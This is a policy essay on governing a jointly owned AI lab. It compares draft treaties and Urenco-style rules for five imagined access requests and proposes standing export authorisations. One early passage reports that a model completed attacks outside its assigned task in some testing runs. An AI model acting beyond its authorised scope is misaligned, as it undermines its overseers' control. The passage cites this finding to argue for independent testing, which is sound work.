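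Nominees from member states would still have a conflict of interest, because their governments own the lab and may share its income. The list should therefore include at least two testers from outside the membership, chosen by a body that gets no money from the lab. E would have to license these outsiders and could quietly block them by not answering their applications. The treaty could set a deadline for E to respond and, if E misses it, hold the release until E does, so that delay would hurt the host as well as the tester.

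Outside testing is useful even when the developer is honest. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags, against 73 for Sol. But in the British institute's simulations, with cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol, according to The Next Web. Both results can be correct because the tasks were different, but a buyer who saw only OpenAI's simulation would have missed the more worrying result.

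The British institute published that result even though it relied on OpenAI's goodwill for access, so depending on a lab does not always stop a tester from publishing. A joint lab should not rely on testers' courage, however. It could pay for testing through a fund that the director does not control, guarantee enough computing time to find a model's limits, and let testers publish without permission after, say, thirty days. Meanwhile, the lab could fix flaws and ask testers to remove details that would help an attacker. If a tester disagreed, independent specialists would decide which details to remove, but they could not alter the tester's conclusion.

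## Five access requests to an imagined joint lab

Intelsat sold a service, Urenco's governments approve exports and the British institute asked to test models. No real organisation has had to answer all these kinds of request under one set of rules, so this section compares them using an imagined joint lab.

Suppose nine governments own a joint lab. The largest, the host, has all the lab's computers on its territory and pays 52 percent of the budget. The other eight pay 6 percent each. The lab is €300 million short this year. If it cannot earn the money, the host will owe €156 million and each of the others €18 million. Five requests arrive in the same month:

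1. The health ministry of a non-member state wants hosted access for its hospitals and would pay €5 million.
2. A drug company from a member state wants a weight licence so that its laboratories, some of them in non-member countries, can run the model on unpublished research. It offers €95 million.
3. A non-member state's AI safety institute wants to test the lab's next model with the safeguards off.
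4. Several universities ask for open release of the lab's previous model.
5. The lab's management wants to sell hosted access through a cloud reseller with customers worldwide, and expects €200 million from it.

The first, second and fifth would together close the gap exactly. The other two would earn nothing.

Under MacAskill's draft for an AGI project, members' votes depend on their contributions, so the host can decide ordinary matters alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and, in his main text, the support of six of the nine founders, so the host or any four other members can block it. A committee like Urenco's would give each government one vote and require all nine to agree.

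Under the European plan, management handles daily business and a board of governments decides on "significant" releases. Votes on the board depend only partly on contributions. If half the votes were shared equally and half in proportion to contributions, the host would have 31.6 percent and each of the other eight members 8.6 percent. Those eight could then reach two-thirds without the host. The host would need an ally to block a vote, although it could still refuse an export licence.

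### The ministry and the drug company

Under the AGI draft, the members would already have voted to deploy the model, and the host alone would decide whether to sign the ministry's contract. The ministry's country would have to be in good standing.

Under the European plan, the ministry might have nobody at the lab to ask, because the lab would host only its most dangerous models itself. Petropoulos and colleagues also make no provision for the governments of non-member states. The executive director would probably decide on the request, and the members might learn of the contract only from management's quarterly report.

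With a committee like Urenco's, much depends on whether a model's answers count as exported "materials". The Almelo treaty, in the text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, lets the companies ask the committee how to interpret the treaty's provisions, but the committee must answer unanimously. A member that opposed the ministry's contract could therefore also block a ruling that no vote was necessary.

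The drug company's request is harder because the company wants a copy of the weights. The AGI draft has rules on releasing weights and on passing intellectual property to companies, but a private licence for research might fall outside both. The preamble to the draft treaty in Forethought's note is another obstacle, because it defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter into an unsafe one. A drug company could hardly guarantee that nobody could steal its copy, and anyone who holds the weights can try to alter the model. On a strict reading, the licence would defeat the treaty's purpose even if the members voted for it. The draft treaty also lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership, so the company's laboratories in non-member countries might be unable to run the model even with a licence.

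The European plan suits the company better, since qualified firms receive weights in return for funding the lab's programmes. But it has no rule on where a licensed firm may keep its copy, so the members would have to decide whether the licence covered laboratories abroad. The plan also suggests a safer option, since Petropoulos and colleagues expect some drug companies to invest in the lab because they need its secure computing. This company could run the model there on its own data without holding the weights, but it would have to trust the host government with its unpublished research.

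The Almelo rules require a unanimous vote to license use of the technology outside the members' territory, but not within it. Subject to the security rules, the company could start work in its laboratories in member states while the nine governments considered whether to license its laboratories elsewhere.

### The safety institute and the universities

Under the AGI draft, the host would decide alone, because the draft has no rule on outside testing.

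The European plan also does not cover access for foreign safety institutes. It allows "very limited external collaboration" on sensitive programmes, and it recommends Britain and Canada as founding members partly because they have safety institutes. This suggests that the testing expertise was meant to come from inside the membership. The executive director would probably decide on a request from an outside institute, perhaps after consulting the independent specialists.

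The Almelo treaty does not mention testing either, but it restricts the transfer of information from the collaboration to outsiders. The institute would need nine votes to take its findings home. The treaty also allows the members to make a collaboration agreement with another state. One agreement could cover many tests, but the model might reach the market before negotiations ended.

Under at least two of the rule sets, the members must vote on the universities' request. The AGI draft classes it as a major decision. The draft's definition of a secure model would count against publication, although the members could argue that it describes the AGI they want to build, not a weaker predecessor. The Urenco rules would require a unanimous vote, because publication passes information to every country at once.

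Under the European plan, the lab would release models openly by default until their capabilities became too dangerous. The specialists would first have to propose the release, and the board would vote on it if it was "significant". Özcan and colleagues reject precedent as a basis for such decisions, so the universities would need a better argument than the model's age or the lab's habit of publishing. A model the lab has replaced may still be more capable than anything others have published.

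Publication would also reduce the reseller's sales. If one customer in ten switched to the free model, the lab would lose about €20 million. The host would have to make up €10.4 million of that, and each other member €1.2 million. The host would therefore have the most to gain from blocking the release.

### The reseller

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes whether to pass "intellectual property rights (and the ability to commercialise)" to a private company. A reseller would sell the service without owning any of the technology. If the members read the clause as covering only companies that receive both the rights and the ability to commercialise, the host could approve the largest contract of the year on its own. The draft also doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that the reseller's customers are in countries in good standing.

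The European plan would probably change the deal, because its preferred option is to license unpublished models. The reseller would then hold the weights itself, and the lab might no longer be able to end the service.

The Urenco rules, read literally, could require nine votes for every foreign customer. The committee could instead approve the reseller once. Under the Almelo treaty, the committee also had to approve clauses with major financial implications in the main contracts between the companies, but only until they had built their first 350 tonnes of annual capacity. A joint lab could likewise require committee approval for its first reseller contract and leave later ones to management.

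If one small member vetoed the reseller deal, it would have to pay €12 million more, while the host would have to pay another €104 million. The host would therefore have good reason to press that member to give way, as Britain and West Germany pressed the Dutch over Brazil.

| Request | AGI project draft | European plan | Unanimous committee | Host's export licence still needed? | Can the lab undo it? |
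|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry: hosted access | Host decides and can block | Silent on non-member governments; probably the executive director decides and can block | All nine decide if answers count as exports; any one can block | Yes, if the host controls hosted access | Yes, for future use |
| Drug company: weight licence | Unclear: host alone, or a major decision that the host or any four others can block | Executive director, or the board if "significant"; then the host with one ally, or any four others, can block | All nine decide for laboratories outside member states; any one can block | Yes, for copies sent abroad | Only on paper |
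| Safety institute: evaluation access | Silent; by default the host decides and can block | Silent; probably the executive director decides and can block | Silent on testing; if findings leave, all nine decide and any one can block | Probably, because answers may contain controlled information | It can end access, but testers keep what they learnt |
| Universities: open release | Major decision; the host or any four others can block | Board decides if "significant"; the host with one ally, or any four others, can block | All nine decide; any one can block | Depends on the host's law on published technology | No |
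| Reseller: hosted access worldwide | Probably the host decides and can block; a major decision if the clause on companies applies | Executive director, or the board if "significant"; then as for the drug company | All nine decide, once or for each customer; any one can block | Yes, if the host controls hosted access | Yes, for future use; only on paper if the reseller holds the weights |

The blocking figures for the European plan assume the invented vote split and a two-thirds threshold. In every row, if the host promised in the treaty to license whatever the members approve, its separate permission would not be needed.

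### Permission in advance

None of these rule sets has a good way to approve many similar requests at once. Good standing comes closest because it covers a whole country, but it lets the host set the price and choose the customers. Export law has a suitable tool, the standing authorisation, which is a general permission for exports of a certain kind to named destinations on fixed conditions. The usual alternative, an individual authorisation, covers one exporter and one recipient, according to the definition EUmonitor reproduces.

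The best-known European example is Union General Export Authorisation EU001, part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) on dual-use goods. It permits exports to Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein) and the United States. It covers every item on the EU's dual-use list except those on a separate list of exclusions. Exporters throughout the EU can rely on the same authorisation, whereas the Typhoon partners have no equivalent.

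The conditions, as the *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* of Ireland's Department of Enterprise summarises them, are short. Exporters declare on the customs form that they are using EU001 and notify their national authority within 30 days of first using it. They may not use it if they know, or if the authority has informed them, that the goods could serve:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
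- a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo;
- as parts for weapons exported without permission.

The last rule lets a government quickly stop a single sale just by informing the exporter of the danger. This resembles the letter Lutnick sent to Anthropic in June 2026, except that under the rule the authority must cite one of the listed uses.

The European Commission can also change the whole list through delegated acts, a simplified procedure described in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. Russia was not on the EU001 list, but the Commission used an urgent version of this procedure to remove it from three other general authorisations, which cover repaired goods, exhibitions and telecommunications equipment. The act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) on 4 May, was to take effect the next day, ten weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although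 separate sanctions already restricted most such exports.

Irish guidance still lists Russia under all three authorisations. It includes a warning to exporters to read the regulation itself, but a small firm might read only the summary. A joint lab should therefore keep one official list that its software checks before opening an account.

Countries can also join a list quickly. Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes that Britain joined EU001 on 1 January 2021, after leaving the EU. Exporters could keep selling most dual-use goods there without an individual licence for each sale. The members of a joint lab could promise the same to a government that leaves, so that its hospitals could still use the model after the government lost its vote.

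### The ministry and the reseller again

Under a standing authorisation, the imagined lab's members would vote once to allow hosted access for public services in listed countries. The authorisation would cover only models already on sale with their safeguards on, and it would exclude military use and resale. The health ministry could then sign a contract with management in days, and management would notify the members within 30 days.

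Each set of rules has a place for such a decision. In the AGI project, the members could adopt the list when they vote to deploy a model, which would stop the host from choosing customers alone. The European lab could include the list in its Safety and Security Framework, which its board of governments already has to approve. A committee like Urenco's could adopt it by one unanimous vote instead of voting on every contract. In each case, the host would need to issue a standing licence covering the same list. Otherwise, the ministry would still have to wait for a second permission.

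The withdrawal rules would need more care than the EU's. A machine that a European company has already delivered keeps working after the buyer's country comes off the list, but hosted access would stop the same day, perhaps while a hospital was relying on it. The lab could refuse new contracts at once but let existing public services keep their access for, say, six months, unless the customer itself had misused the model.

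For the reseller, suppose that 6,000 of its 10,000 customers are in member states, 3,500 are in cleared countries and 500 are elsewhere. A committee that had to decide unanimously and treated every customer outside the member states as a separate export would have to vote 4,000 times. With a standing authorisation for cleared countries, only the 500 would need individual approval. If every customer paid the same, the other 9,500 would bring in €190 million of the expected €200 million, so only €10 million would depend on the members' decisions in the difficult cases.

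The reseller would have to do much of the checking. According to the regulation's preamble, in the copy published by Lexaris, exporters are expected to screen their transactions through an internal compliance programme suited to their size. The lab could require the reseller to verify each customer's identity and country, and to report sales by country every year. It should also insist on a separate code for each customer, because otherwise it could not tell the reseller's customers apart or block one account without blocking them all.

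But the reseller would earn money from every customer it accepted, and a company in a cleared country could secretly buy access for someone elsewhere. Random checks by the lab would catch some of these sales. The contract should let the lab suspend the reseller if it stops checking customers, and the lab would need a few large customers of its own to afford a suspension.

A standing authorisation would be much less suitable for weight licences. The EU does have one, EU007, for technology transfers within a company group, and the drug company's request resembles such a transfer. EU007 covers 16 countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. The parent company must be in the EU or an EU001 country and guarantee that its subsidiaries comply, and the exporter must notify its authority at least 30 days before the first transfer. A joint lab could copy the guarantee and the advance notice.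 It should still ask its members to approve each weight licence, because an annual report would reach them long after a copy had leaked.

### Favoured and unfavoured countries

The obvious objection is that such lists favour some countries over others. The EU001 destinations are all rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. EU002 adds Argentina, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey but covers far fewer goods. If a joint lab copied EU001, wealthy allies would get access in days, while a ministry in Kenya would wait for a vote, even though its hospitals might have fewer alternatives. The lab's members would probably base their list on alliances as much as on real differences in risk.

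A country outside EU001 is no worse off in law than before, because exporters can still apply for individual licences. But applications from unlisted countries might move more slowly than if everyone had to apply, because a lab with a budget gap would assign its staff to the customers it could sign fastest. The lab could limit this delay by setting a deadline for decisions on unlisted countries and publishing its refusals. The Commission already reports each year to the European Parliament and the governments on the number, value and destination of the licences granted and refused.

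A better reply is that a standing authorisation does not have to favour a small group. EU008, which authorises exports of certain encryption products, covers every destination except 41 named countries, those already on EU001, and places under arms embargoes or relevant EU sanctions. That leaves more than 100 countries, including Kenya. The safeguards apply to the product and the seller. The encryption must use published or commercially approved standards, users must be unable to change it, and exporters must register and report at least once a year. Hosted access to a released model could meet similar conditions, since customers cannot alter the weights and the lab can cut them off.

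The choice between listing approved countries and listing excluded ones also affects who benefits from a deadlock. If the committee must be unanimous to add a country to the list, any one member can keep Kenya out under an approved list, or keep it in under an exclusion list. For ordinary hosted access, an exclusion list would be fairer to outsiders, and the lab could still refuse a particular customer that misused the model. The members could keep a short approved list for versions with weaker safeguards, such as a version for companies that defend computer networks.
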